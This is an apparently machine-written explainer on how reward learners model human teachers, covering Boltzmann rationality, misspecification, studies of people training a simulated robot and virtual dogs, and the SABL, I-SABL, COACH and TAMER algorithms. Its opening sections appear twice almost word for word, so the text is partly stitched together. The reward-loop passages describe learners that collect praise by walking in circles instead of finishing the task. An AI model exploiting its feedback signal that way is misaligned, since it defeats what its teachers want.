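# Adapting Reward Learners to Human Teachers, or Training Teachers to Fit the Algorithm

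## Why teachers and reward learners misunderstand each other

Reward learning is a family of methods for getting a robot or a program to do what a person wants when nobody can write the goal down precisely. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which is a rule that scores behaviour with a number, and the machine learns by trial and error to make that number as large as possible. Good reward functions are hard to write because programmers can't easily anticipate everything that matters. A cleaning robot scored only on the dirt it collects has no reason to steer round a vase, and a programmer who accounts for the vase may still overlook other hazards. Reward learning gets the reward function, or the behaviour itself, from people. A person, called the teacher, praises the robot, corrects its arm, demonstrates the task or picks the better of two attempts,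 and an algorithm, called the reward learner, infers from that evidence what the person wants.

Suppose a teacher presses a "good" button just as a robot turns towards a bowl. She may approve of the turn or of the step before it, or she may mean that the bowl comes next. The learner can't tell which from the press alone. To infer what she wants, it needs a teacher model, an assumption about how likely each piece of feedback is given what the teacher wants. Nearly every learner has one, even if its designers never wrote it out.

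### Where the teacher model sits

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, put many kinds of feedback into one mathematical form, by treating each piece of feedback as a choice. The person picks an option, written c*, from a set of options C. For a comparison, C holds the two attempts on display. For a demonstration, C contains every route the person could have shown, though nobody ever lists them. When someone hits the off switch, C has two members: pressing the switch and leaving it alone. The learner then applies Bayes' rule:

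P(r | c*) ∝ P(c* | r) × P(r)

Here r is a candidate reward function, P(r) is its probability before the feedback, and P(r | c*) is its probability afterwards. The sign ∝ means "proportional to": the learner computes the product on the right for every candidate, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. The term P(c* | r), the probability of this feedback from a person who wants r, is the teacher model. The usual choice for it is the Boltzmann rule, also known as "noisy rationality":

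P(c* | r) = exp(β · r(ψ(c*))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c))), with the sum running over every option c in C

The function ψ translates options into robot behaviour. The learner needs it because r can score behaviour but not a button press or a sentence. Pressing the off switch, for instance, translates into the robot's path up to that moment followed by standing still. The exponential function, exp, makes an option exponentially more likely as its reward rises, and the sum in the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one. The rationality coefficient, β, is 0 for a person who picks at random, and as β grows without limit the person always picks the best option (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022, *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*).

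How much a learner infers from one answer depends heavily on β. Suppose a robot can cross a rug or go round it, and the learner starts with two equally probable candidates. Going round is worth one point more under the first candidate, and crossing is worth one point more under the second. The teacher picks the route round the rug. With β = 1, the rule gives that choice a probability of 0.73 under the first candidate and 0.27 under the second, so the probability of the first candidate rises from 50% to 73%. With β = 5, it rises above 99%. The two cases differ only in what the learner assumes about the teacher. If she picked that route by mistake, the learner with β = 5 is now almost certain of the wrong candidate.

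The earliest work on learning from demonstrations (inverse reinforcement learning) assumed teachers who make no mistakes. The noisy version, the Boltzmann rule, is an improvement because it tolerates many kinds of error, while the assumption of a perfectly optimal teacher tolerates none, as *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves. For choices between two things, the Boltzmann rule reduces to the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) still describes an optimal or noisily optimal teacher as the typical assumption in the field.

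But the Boltzmann rule covers only mistakes that scatter around the best option and become rarer as they lose more reward. People's mistakes are often biased in one direction. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in a grid world. A person who looks no more than four steps ahead considers only the reward at the bottom of the grid and walks to it. A learner that assumes Boltzmann choice infers that the reward at the top can't be much bigger, even though the person never considered it. In the paper's simulations, using the wrong model of the person harmed inference far more than the type of irrationality affected it.

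This mismatch between the teacher model and the teacher's behaviour is called misspecification, and it is hard to detect from the feedback alone. The learner receives only c*, so errors in the teacher model can lead it to a wrong conclusion about r, which represents what the teacher wants.

### Sophie's Kitchen

In 2006, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal tested one such assumption in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*. They asked 18 participants to teach Sophie, a simulated robot in a video game, to bake a cake in a kitchen with roughly 10,000 possible states. Sophie ran Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a value for each action in each situation and updates it as rewards arrive. Participants couldn't tell Sophie what to do. They could only send a reward between −1 and 1, at any moment, by dragging the mouse up or down, and could click on an object to show that the reward was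 about it. The algorithm ignored these clicks, but the researchers logged them to find out what people meant. The instructions described all these messages as feedback. As a group, the participants had some experience with machine learning, which they rated at 3.7 out of 7 on average. Each earned $5 to $10, depending on how much of the cake Sophie could finish alone.

Only one person failed to teach the task, but the participants did three things that Q-learning doesn't account for. First, they used rewards to guide future actions. Of the 18 participants, 15 rewarded the bowl or the tray while it sat empty on the shelf, which the researchers read as a hint to use it, and eight people gave fewer than half of their object rewards to the object Sophie had last used. Second, they gave more praise than criticism. On average, 69.8% of rewards were positive, and most people already favoured praise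 in the first quarter of training, before Sophie was getting much right. Third, they changed their behaviour as their idea of Sophie changed. The number of rewards per action averaged 0.77 and rose over the first three quarters, apparently because people worked out that the rewards were helping, while many stopped clicking on objects once they noticed that it did nothing. The study was small and had no comparison group, and a software fault interrupted four sessions, so some of the analysis rests on 13 people. The interface probably also encouraged hints by letting people point at objects.

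## Why teachers and reward learners misunderstand each other

Reward learning is a family of methods for getting a robot or a program to do what a person wants when nobody can write the goal down precisely. In ordinary reinforcement learning, where a machine learns by trial and error, a programmer supplies a reward function, a rule that scores behaviour with a number the machine tries to maximise. A cleaning robot that earns points only for collecting dirt earns nothing for steering round a vase, and a programmer who adds a penalty for hitting the vase may still forget to add one for hitting the cat. Reward learning gets the rule, or the behaviour itself, from people. A person, called the teacher, praises the robot, corrects its arm, demonstrates the task or picks the better of two attempts, and an algorithm, called the reward learner, infers from that evidence what the teacher wants.

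When a teacher presses a "good" button just as a robot turns towards a bowl, she may approve of the turn or of the step before it, or she may mean that the bowl comes next. The press alone isn't enough to determine which. To infer what she wants, the learner needs a teacher model, an assumption about how likely each piece of feedback is given what the teacher wants. Nearly every learner has one, even if its designers never wrote it out.

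### Where the teacher model sits

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, put many kinds of feedback into one mathematical form by treating each piece of feedback as a choice. The person picks an option, written c*, from a set of options C. For a comparison, C holds the two attempts on display. For a demonstration, C contains every route the person could have shown, though nobody ever lists them. When someone hits the off switch, C has two members: pressing the switch and leaving it alone. The learner then applies Bayes' rule:

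P(r | c*) ∝ P(c* | r) × P(r)

Here r is a candidate reward function, P(r) is its probability before the feedback, and P(r | c*) is its probability afterwards. The sign ∝ means "proportional to": the learner computes the product on the right for every candidate, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. The term P(c* | r), the probability of this feedback from a person who wants r, is the teacher model. The usual choice for it is the Boltzmann, or "noisily rational", rule:

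P(c* | r) = exp(β · r(ψ(c*))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c))), where the sum runs over every option c in C

The function ψ translates options into robot behaviour. The learner needs it because r can score only behaviour, not a button press or a sentence. Pressing the off switch, for instance, translates into the robot's path up to that moment followed by standing still. The function exp makes an option exponentially more likely as its reward rises, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to one. β is the rationality coefficient. When β = 0, the person picks at random, and as β grows without limit, the person always picks the best option (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022, *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*).

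What the learner infers from a choice depends heavily on β. Suppose a robot can cross a rug or go round it, and the learner starts with two equally probable candidate reward functions. Going round is worth one point more under the first, and crossing is worth one point more under the second. The teacher picks the route round the rug. With β = 1, the rule gives that choice a probability of 0.73 under the first candidate and 0.27 under the second, so the probability of the first candidate rises from 50% to 73%. With β = 5, it rises above 99%, although the teacher made the same choice and only the assumption about her changed. If she chose that route by mistake, the learner with β = 5 is now almost certain of the wrong candidate.

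The earliest work on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from demonstrations, assumed teachers who make no mistakes. The Boltzmann rule, which assumes noisy teachers, is an improvement. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that the assumption of a perfectly optimal teacher tolerates no error, while the Boltzmann rule tolerates many kinds. For choices between two options, the rule reduces to the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) still describes an optimal or noisily optimal teacher as the field's typical assumption.

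But the Boltzmann rule describes mistakes that scatter around the best option and become rarer the more reward they lose. People's mistakes often lean in one direction. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in a grid world, where a short-sighted person who looks no more than four steps ahead considers only the reward at the bottom of the grid and walks to it. A learner that assumes Boltzmann choice infers that the reward at the top can't be much bigger, even though the person never considered it. In the paper's simulations, using the wrong model of the person harmed inference far more than the type of irrationality affected it when the learner had the right model.

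This mismatch between the teacher model and the teacher's actual behaviour is called misspecification. It is hard to detect from the feedback alone. The learner receives only the feedback c*, so errors in its model of her behaviour can lead it to infer the wrong reward r and misjudge what she wants.

### Sophie's Kitchen

Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal tested one such assumption on real people in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006). Their 18 participants taught Sophie, a simulated robot in a video game, to bake a cake in a kitchen with roughly 10,000 possible states. Sophie ran Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a value for each action in each situation and revises those values as rewards arrive. Participants couldn't tell Sophie what to do; they could only send a reward between −1 and 1, at any moment, by dragging the mouse up or down. They could also click on an object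 to make the reward about that object. The click had no effect on the algorithm, but the researchers logged it to learn what people meant. The instructions described all these messages as feedback. As a group the participants were hardly novices, rating their experience with machine learning at 3.7 out of 7 on average. Each earned $5 to $10, depending on how much of the baking Sophie could do alone.

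Only one person failed to teach the task, but the participants did three things that Q-learning does not account for. First, they used rewards to guide future actions. Fifteen of the 18 rewarded the bowl or the tray while it sat empty on the shelf, which the researchers interpreted as a hint to use it, and eight people gave fewer than half of their object rewards to the object Sophie had last used. Second, they favoured praise. On average 69.8% of rewards were positive, and most people already favoured praise in the first quarter of training, before Sophie was getting much right. Third, they changed how they taught as their understanding of Sophie changed. They averaged 0.77 rewards per action, and this rate rose over the first three quarters of training, apparently because they saw that the rewards were helping. Many stopped clicking on objects once they noticed that it had no effect. The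 study was small and had no comparison group, and a software fault interrupted four sessions, so some of the analysis rests on 13 people. Letting people click on objects also rather encourages them to give hints.

A hint sent as reward causes problems when the learner credits it to the wrong action. If Sophie has just turned to face the shelf and the teacher rewards the bowl, Q-learning raises the value of turning and records nothing specific to the bowl. Broekens, in *Robot Learning from Feedback*, distinguishes feedback, which comes after an action, from guidance, which comes before it. People mix the two, so a learner can't simply treat everything a person sends as reward. In a companion paper also titled *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) changed Sophie's algorithm to accept guidance and reported significant improvements in its learning.

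The mismatch persists twenty years later. In *Teaching is a Process*, Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) showed 34 people videos of two simulated robots at early, middle and late stages of learning and asked how they would help. The 204 answers included praise and punishment, but also corrective advice, demonstrations, plain information (a map of the room, the location of the dirt) and deliberately holding back. The participants didn't actually teach the robots, so the study records only what people think they would do. The researchers chose this design because they suspect that people in live sessions adjust their teaching to compensate for the learner's quirks.

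Timing is another source of confusion. In *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026) compared when the robots in 20 papers updated what they had learned with when their teachers would have noticed a change. Some of the robots followed a script and learned nothing, yet their teachers still exaggerated movements and adjusted their timing to help the robot. The 20 papers came from a single reference list, so they can't show how common this is.

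### Changing the learner or changing the person

Designers can close the gap by adapting the learner or training the teacher. Adapting the learner means changing P(c* | r) to describe people better, for example by assigning some probability to a reward being a hint. Training the teacher means keeping the formula and instructing people, practising with them or restricting what they can do until their feedback fits it. Cakmak and Thomaz's 2010 paper *Optimality of Human Teachers for Robot Learners* found that untrained people were suboptimal teachers and argued for both approaches.

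Adapting the learner lets people teach in the way that comes naturally to them. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) make the less obvious case for training the teachers. They argue that even a better model of people won't fully match how they give feedback, because people differ from one another and some of what influences them is hard to model. They add that even a perfect model of how everyone gives feedback might not be the one an engineer wants, if a different model allows simpler algorithms, needs less data or comes with mathematical guarantees.

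In the notation above, training people to suit an algorithm is supposed to alter only the step from r to c*. It isn't meant to change r, which represents what the person wants. Someone asked which of two drives scored more points, and then which showed better decisions, may give two different answers with no change in what she cares about. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues could separate what people valued from how they answered because they taught every participant the point values of a simple game and held those values fixed. A shift in the answers could then reflect a shift in how people applied the values.

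Outside an experiment, nobody can check this so directly, because r is what the learner is trying to find out. Earlier work gives some reason for concern. It found that people who believe their answers will shape a learning system sometimes override their own judgement to instil the norms they think it should have. A training programme therefore still has to show that it changes how people express a goal without changing the goal itself, even though the distinction is clear in theory.

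### Robustness and scalability

Either approach can look good when its assumptions hold and it is tried on one task with a few teachers, so two further tests matter when comparing them.

Robustness is how well a reward learner performs when its assumption about the teacher is wrong. If the learner has been adapted to people, the assumption fails for anyone its richer model doesn't describe. If teachers are trained instead, it fails for those who misunderstood the lesson, slipped back into old habits or never had the lesson.

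A reward learner can infer a badly wrong reward function even when its model of the teacher is almost right. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves this for tasks with continuous actions, alongside a more encouraging theorem. For any teacher model and any set of demonstrations, there is a possible teacher who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts and would most likely produce those demonstrations, but whose real reward function is far from the inferred one. The squared error exceeds half the largest possible squared distance between two candidate reward functions. The construction is contrived, since it distorts the teacher's behaviour at precisely the actions in the data.

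The encouraging theorem rules such cases out with a smoothness condition. Roughly, once a rising reward has made an action less attractive, a further rise can't make it attractive again. Then

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the teacher model

where c is a positive constant that measures how strongly the condition holds, and the error in the model is its divergence from the teacher's real behaviour, averaged over the situations the teacher visits. Under that condition, halving the error in the model halves the bound. The condition can fail even in a simple navigation problem, though Hong and colleagues found that many natural biases satisfy it.

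*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) reports a more pessimistic result for some errors. A wide class of teacher models is not robust to even the smallest mistake about how steeply the teacher discounts later rewards or how the world responds to actions. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the 2024 proofs apply where different reward functions can produce identical behaviour, while Hong and colleagues assume that the data single out one reward.

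A wrong β, by contrast, is harmless in the 2024 analysis, but Ghosal and colleagues found that overestimating it can badly damage what the learner infers. The amount of data probably explains the difference. A learner that knows the teacher's behaviour completely will get only the scale of the reward wrong, which leaves the ranking of behaviours intact. The learner in the Ghosal study had five pieces of feedback and could become confident in a mistake. Ghosal and colleagues advise erring on the low side when estimating β.

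Scalability here means how much work a method takes as the number of teachers, tasks and algorithms grows. To estimate β for a person, Ghosal and colleagues first gave that person four known goals to pursue and collected five pieces of feedback on each. Each person therefore gave twenty answers before the five used to learn the unknown goal. With a thousand teachers, this step would take 20,000 answers. The researchers chose the procedure for its simplicity, and note that one could also estimate β from feedback about an unknown goal.

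Every new teacher has to be trained, and an algorithm with a different teacher model may require different training. Building a better general model of people takes researchers a lot of work, but they only have to do it once, and new teachers then need no training. This works only if people are similar enough for one model to fit them all.

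## Learners that read praise, criticism and silence as messages

A reward-maximising learner such as Q-learning treats praise as points and looks for the behaviour that collects the most. If a teacher praises every step of progress, the learner can collect more points by repeating those steps than by finishing the task. Other learners avoid this problem by treating praise, criticism and even silence as evidence about which actions the teacher considers correct.

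### Reward loops

Suppose a dog stands on the first of two path tiles, and the second tile leads into a house. The teacher gives the dog 1 point for every step towards the house, including the step through the door, and takes off half a point for a step back. Going straight in earns 2 points and ends the session. Stepping back from the second tile and forward again earns −0.5 + 1 = 0.5 points. If the session lasts at most ten steps, the dog can earn the most, 4 points, by going back and forth four times and walking through the door on the tenth step. If the session has no limit, the dog can keep earning points forever by never going in.

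Most reinforcement learners discount later rewards, multiplying each by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for every step of delay. Mild discounting doesn't remove the loop. With γ = 0.9, going straight in is worth 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, while going back and forth forever is worth about 2.9. In this example, the dog prefers going straight in only if γ is below about 0.82.

The teacher could remove the loop by rewarding only the step through the door, or by making the penalty for a step back as large as the reward for a step forward. But she has a reason to do this only if she thinks of praise as a reward for the learner to maximize. If by "good dog" she means "that was the right step", her feedback correctly marks steps forward as right and steps back as wrong, and a learner that interprets it this way walks into the house.

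### How people train a virtual dog

Psychologists have often assumed that praise and punishment work through the same mechanisms by which people and animals learn from the rest of their surroundings (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017, *Social is special*). On that view, a good teacher rewards the right behaviour. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) used reward loops to test whether people teach this way. Workers on the website Amazon Mechanical Turk trained virtual dogs on a grid of nine tiles, where a four-step path led round a garden and into a house.

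In the first experiment, 39 people each watched 24 dogs make one move apiece, covering every possible move. They answered each move on a slider that ran from a mild shock (−1) through scolding, doing nothing and praise to a few treats (+1). The researchers added up the answers along routes that return to their starting point. One route follows the path for three steps and cuts back through the garden to the start. It earned a dog +1.20 on average, so a dog trying to maximize its total score would keep walking it.

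This sum assumes that a scolding and a word of praise cancel out, which participants might dispute. So the researchers also asked them which mixtures of punishment and reward a dog would prefer to nothing. By their answers, 36 of the 39 had created at least one loop worth repeating. A follow-up with 80 people checked whether the slider had mixed two kinds of response, since a shock is a physical penalty and a scolding is more of a message. Half the participants could give only shocks, taps, rubs and biscuits, and the other half could give only scolding and praise. The loops appeared about as often, in 36 of 40 people in the first group and 35 of 40 in the second.

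Two further experiments tested whether people start with generous praise and withdraw it once the dog knows the way. Each participant trained a single dog, which followed a script and improved whatever the participant did. After two perfect days, 37 people still gave the six-step loop an average of +0.67. After seven perfect days, 41 other people gave it +0.19, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. People do cut their rewards, but slowly. On the day of that last test, they still gave about 0.43 for correct steps on the way to the house.

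The strongest evidence comes from three experiments in which the learners actually learned. Each had 180 participants, divided among six algorithms. Four of the algorithms maximised reward. The other two, which Ho and colleagues call action-signalling, used Bayes' rule to infer the behaviour the teacher wanted, assuming that people reward correct actions and punish incorrect ones. Participants taught all six to stay on the path, but only the action-signalling learners then reliably went into the house. The reward-maximisers tended to stay outside collecting praise. Participants teaching the reward-maximisers saw this happen over ten game days, but they reduced their praise for the intermediate steps no more than people whose dogs were succeeding. Algorithms that were better at maximising reward tended to do worse. The pattern held when the learner never explored at random, and when it was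 presented as a four-year-old boy going to the bathroom instead of a dog going into the house.

Simulated teachers taught all six algorithms the task by giving a large reward for reaching the house and mild punishments for entering the garden or walking backwards. People didn't teach that way, but nobody had explained to them how their dog learned. The experiments therefore don't show whether a short lesson would have helped.

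They also depend on a learner whose only reward is the teacher's feedback. A real robot usually has some reason to save time or power. The six-step loop earned an average of 0.2 points a step, so a larger penalty on every step would make it lose points overall. That penalty wouldn't necessarily remove the shorter loops, some of which earned more per step.

Not everyone uses praise to mean "correct" either. The researchers grouped the 39 people in the first experiment by their answers. Fifteen rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 rewarded any step onto a path tile, even a step away from the house, although 11 of them had written beforehand that the dog should end up at the house. The remaining eight fell into several small groups. A learner that takes praise to mean "correct" would be misled by a teacher who praises steps away from the house. But *Teaching with Rewards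 and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), an earlier report of the same experiment, found only one person among the 39 who taught the way a reward-maximiser would need.

People seem to think about punishing other people in a similar way. In experiments that *Punishment* describes, participants expected a punishment that only conveyed a message to work as well as one that made the offender worse off.

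### What silence means

Teachers often don't respond, and a learner that works with points has to give silence a number. If praise is +1 and criticism is −1, the obvious choice is 0. But Loftin, Peng and colleagues point out in *Learning Something from Nothing* that it's unclear what the learner should do with a 0. It is better than criticism, which suggests keeping the action, but worse than praise, which suggests trying another.

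The right answer depends on the teacher. Many dog trainers give treats for correct behaviour and hardly ever punish, so when they withhold a treat the dog has probably made a mistake. Other teachers speak up only when something goes wrong, and their silence means "carry on". Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014), in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, built a learner called SABL, for strategy-aware Bayesian learning, that takes these habits into account. The Boltzmann rule models a person choosing among options. SABL's teacher model instead describes how a person responds to a single action:

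1. The teacher judges whether the action matches the behaviour she wants. Her judgement is wrong with probability ε, the error rate.
2. If she judges the action correct, she stays silent with probability μ⁺ and otherwise praises it.
3. If she judges it incorrect, she stays silent with probability μ⁻ and otherwise criticises it.

Multiplying out these steps gives the probability of each response:

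| Response | If the action was correct | If the action was incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | (1 − ε)(1 − μ⁺) | ε(1 − μ⁺) |
| Criticism | ε(1 − μ⁻) | (1 − ε)(1 − μ⁻) |
| Silence | (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻ | εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻ |

A teacher who mostly praises might misjudge 5% of actions and stay silent after 10% of the actions she thinks correct and 90% of those she thinks incorrect. If the action was correct, the probability of silence is 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.14. If it was incorrect, the probability is 0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.86. A learner that gave the action a 50% chance of being correct lowers that to 14% after she stays silent.

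SABL makes this calculation for every action it could have taken. Suppose a dog can run in four directions to chase a rat, and each has a 25% chance of being the one the teacher wants. The dog runs left and the teacher says nothing. SABL multiplies the probability of "left" by 0.14 and each of the others by 0.86, then rescales them to add up to one. "Left" falls to 5% and the others rise to about 32% each. The next time the rat appears in the same place, the dog runs up and the teacher praises it. Praise has a probability of 0.855 if "up" is correct and 0.045 if it isn't, so "up" rises to 90%. SABL always takes the action with the highest probability and needs to store only the current probabilities.

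If μ⁺ and μ⁻ are equal, silence is equally likely after correct and incorrect actions, so SABL learns nothing from it. Advise, a Bayesian learner published by Griffith and colleagues in 2013, also treats feedback as a label for the right action and learns nothing about the teacher's wishes from silence.

A teacher with the opposite habit stays silent after 90% of the actions she thinks correct and 10% of those she thinks incorrect. When the dog runs the right way, she says nothing with probability 0.86. The same learner still uses a model of a teacher who mostly praises, so it cuts the probability that this action is correct from 50% to 14%. After a second silence the probability is below 3%, whereas a learner with the right model would have reached 97%. Wrong actions lose probability too, because this teacher criticises them, so the learner keeps switching and never settles.

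In the reverse case, the teacher mostly praises but the learner expects one who mostly criticises, so it treats her silence after an error as approval. It can then settle on the first wrong action it tries.

### Working out the teacher's habit

Designers rarely know μ⁺ and μ⁻ in advance. Loftin and colleagues' second algorithm, I-SABL (the I stands for "inferring"), estimates them during training. For example, once praise has shown which way the dog should run when the rat comes from the top of the screen, the learner can check how the teacher responded to its earlier wrong moves there. If she usually stayed silent, her silence elsewhere probably also means "wrong".

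The difficulty is that the learner needs the correct actions to work out the habit, and needs the habit to work out the correct actions. I-SABL deals with this by expectation maximisation, a standard method that alternates between the two. It starts with a random guess at the whole behaviour the teacher wants. In the expectation step, it assumes that the guess is right and calculates how well each possible pair of μ⁺ and μ⁻ explains the feedback so far. In the maximisation step, it uses those results to choose a new action for each situation, the one with the highest score:

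score = α × (number of praises − number of criticisms) + β × (number of silences)

The counts cover the times the learner took that action in that situation. Apart from a shared constant, which doesn't affect which action wins, α is ln((1 − ε)/ε). The weight β is the average of

ln(probability of silence if correct / probability of silence if incorrect)

over all pairs of μ⁺ and μ⁻, with more weight on pairs that explain the feedback better. I-SABL repeats the two steps until the guess stops changing.

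The sign of β determines whether silence counts for or against an action. With ε = 0.05, α is 2.94. If the learner assigns probability 1 to the mostly praising teacher from the example, β is ln(0.14/0.86) = −1.82, so a silence counts against an action about 60% as much as a criticism. For the mostly criticising teacher, β is +1.82, so silence counts in the action's favour. When the learner has no information about which kind of teacher it has, the possibilities cancel out, so β is close to zero.

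### Trials with people

Loftin and colleagues tested the algorithms online by having participants teach a cartoon dog to chase rats out of a field. A rat appeared every two seconds at one of 12 points, the dog ran in one of four directions, and the participant could reward it, punish it or do nothing. The dog's choice had no effect on where the next rat appeared, so there were no loops to exploit, and any advantage over a points-based learner had to come from something else.

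Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) gave a longer account of the work in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*. They sorted 227 training sessions, run by 105 volunteers, according to when the teacher responded. In 125 sessions the teacher was reward-focused, responding to most correct actions and ignoring most mistakes. In 93 the teacher was balanced, responding to most actions of both kinds. Only six sessions were punishment-focused, and in the other three the teacher rarely responded. Many volunteers trained more than one dog and so are counted more than once.

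The researchers had recruited partly from dog-training forums, which probably inflated the reward-focused share. Later studies on Mechanical Turk also suggest this, since 446 of 519 sessions were balanced and 59 were reward-focused, though this count leaves out sessions in which the learner got less than half the task right. Replacing the dog with a robot made no significant difference.

Loftin and colleagues ran two studies to compare the algorithms. In the first, 71 people trained at least one dog to the end. SABL reached a perfect policy (the right direction for all 12 points) in 53% of sessions. Two points-based learners did so in 17% and 19%. One skipped silences and the other counted them as 0.

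SABL's advantage must have come from how it used praise and criticism, because it assumed a balanced teacher and so ignored silence, as the other two learners did. SABL counted only the last response to each action, which let people correct a slip, whereas the other two added up every response. The study didn't test this difference separately.

The second study does provide evidence about silence. It recruited only from dog-training forums, and 26 people trained at least one dog to the end. I-SABL reached a perfect policy in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for SABL, which still assumed a balanced teacher. The two took about equally long to get half or three-quarters of the task right. I-SABL did better only after that, which makes sense because it needs some clear feedback before it can infer the teacher's habit. The sample was small and most of the people in it were used to withholding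 treats, so the result is weak evidence about teachers in general.

The papers conclude that their algorithms need less feedback. For human teachers, however, they report the number of actions and not the number of responses. Only the simulations count both. In one, a simulated teacher guided a learner through a 15 by 15 grid with 192 possible tasks, using the same error rate and probabilities of silence as the worked examples. Each cell gives the average number of steps before the learner identified the task, followed by the number of times the teacher praised or criticised it:

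| Learner | Balanced teacher | Reward-focused teacher | Punishment-focused teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-SABL | 44 steps, 39 responses | 69 steps, 54 responses | 76 steps, 15 responses |
| SABL, assuming balanced | 47 steps, 41 responses | 153 steps, 71 responses | 191 steps, 37 responses |
| SABL, assuming reward-focused | 67 steps, 60 responses | 65 steps, 51 responses | usually failed |
| SABL, assuming punishment-focused | 66 steps, 58 responses | usually failed | 51 steps, 11 responses |

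With a reward-focused teacher, I-SABL more than halved the number of steps and reduced the number of responses by about a quarter, though the margins of error on the responses overlap. The reduction in responses was clearer with a punishment-focused teacher, at 60%, but hardly any real sessions were punishment-focused. The simulated teachers also followed the model's assumptions exactly, which made the conditions favourable.

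The failures in the table matter more for robustness. If designers have to fix the teacher's habit in advance, assuming a balanced teacher is the safe choice. The learner then gets no information from silence, but it never takes silence to mean the opposite of what the teacher meant. I-SABL recovered most of that information without the habit being specified in advance.

Real teachers depart from I-SABL's model in ways that the algorithm can't correct. The model assumes that a teacher's habit stays the same, but in the first study 15% of sessions changed category halfway through, most often from reward-focused to balanced. One participant began by rewarding every correct move and later rewarded only some of them, so silence no longer meant "wrong". Another gave as many as five rewards for a single success, and SABL would have counted only the last. The model also doesn't allow for late responses,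 which a learner may credit to the wrong action. It does allow for plain mistakes, which were uncommon, making up about 8.5% of explicit responses among the volunteers and 3.4% in one of the Mechanical Turk studies.

### Praise that depends on how well the learner is doing

SABL also assumes that an action is either right or wrong, however good the learner has become. Teachers may instead judge an action against what they have come to expect from the learner. A clumsy step towards the house deserves praise if the dog usually runs into the garden, but perhaps a scolding if it usually walks straight in.

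MacGlashan and colleagues built this into an algorithm called COACH in 2017. They found that feedback depends on the learner's policy, its current way of choosing actions, and therefore read it as an advantage instead of a reward, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. The advantage of an action is how much better it is than what the learner would do on average:

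A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the long-run value of taking action a in situation s and then following the current policy, and V(s) is the average of those values, weighted by how often the policy picks each action. If the correct turn at a junction is worth 10 and the wrong turn 0, a learner that chooses correctly half the time has an average of 5, so the correct turn has an advantage of +5 and the wrong turn −5. Once the learner chooses correctly 90% of the time, the average is 9 and the advantages are +1 and −9. When it always chooses correctly, the correct turn has an advantage of zero. A teacher whose feedback follows the advantage will praise less and criticise mistakes more sharply as the learner improves.

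COACH uses the person's feedback, f, where a standard learning rule would use the advantage:

θ ← θ + η × f × ∇ log π(a | s)

The numbers θ determine the policy π, η sets the size of each change, and the last term is the direction of change in θ that makes the action more likely. Praise makes the action more likely and criticism makes it less likely. If people's feedback follows the advantage, the algorithm converges. COACH doesn't add up expected future praise, so it gains nothing by walking in circles. But silence makes f zero and leaves the policy unchanged, so COACH learns nothing from a reward-focused teacher's silence, even though that silence could be informative.

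The experiments with virtual dogs partly support this account. Rewards shrank as the dog improved, and one of Loftin's participants described tolerating early mistakes and punishing later ones "since the dog had 'learned'". But an advantage should fall to zero once the dog performs perfectly, and teachers in Ho's study still gave correct steps about 0.43 after seven perfect days. This leftover praise does little harm in COACH, since it only reinforces the correct step. Praise for walking backwards would do more harm, because COACH would make it more likely.

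TAMER, which Knox and Stone introduced in 2009, is simpler. It learns to predict how much reward the person will give for each action and takes the action with the highest predicted reward. Because it considers only the response to the next action, it isn't drawn into loops either. But it treats the person's reward for an action as fixed. A teacher might give 0.5 for a half-right move early on, when it was an improvement, and later only 0.4 for the perfect move, which she has come to expect. TAMER would then favour the half-right move. COACH can handle this change, because the teacher will presumably start to criticise the half-right move once the learner can do better.

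### Work since 2025

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the methods now used to train language models, presents TAMER as one of the first approaches to resemble them. In TAMER, people scored a program's actions, an algorithm learned a reward model from the scores, and that model trained the program. Researchers have since moved largely from scores to comparisons between two attempts, but the question of what a score means remains. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* treats the finding that human feedback is not an ordinary reward as the main theoretical contribution of this line of work. It separates TAMER, which replaces the task's own reward with predicted human reward, from Advise and COACH, which use feedback to adjust the policy more directly.

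Some newer learners can use more than one kind of signal. *Interactive Program Synthesis for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations* (2025) describes methods that combine corrections, scores and implicit approval, and that ask the person a question when they are uncertain. Asking could clarify what a silence meant, but it would take more of the teacher's time.

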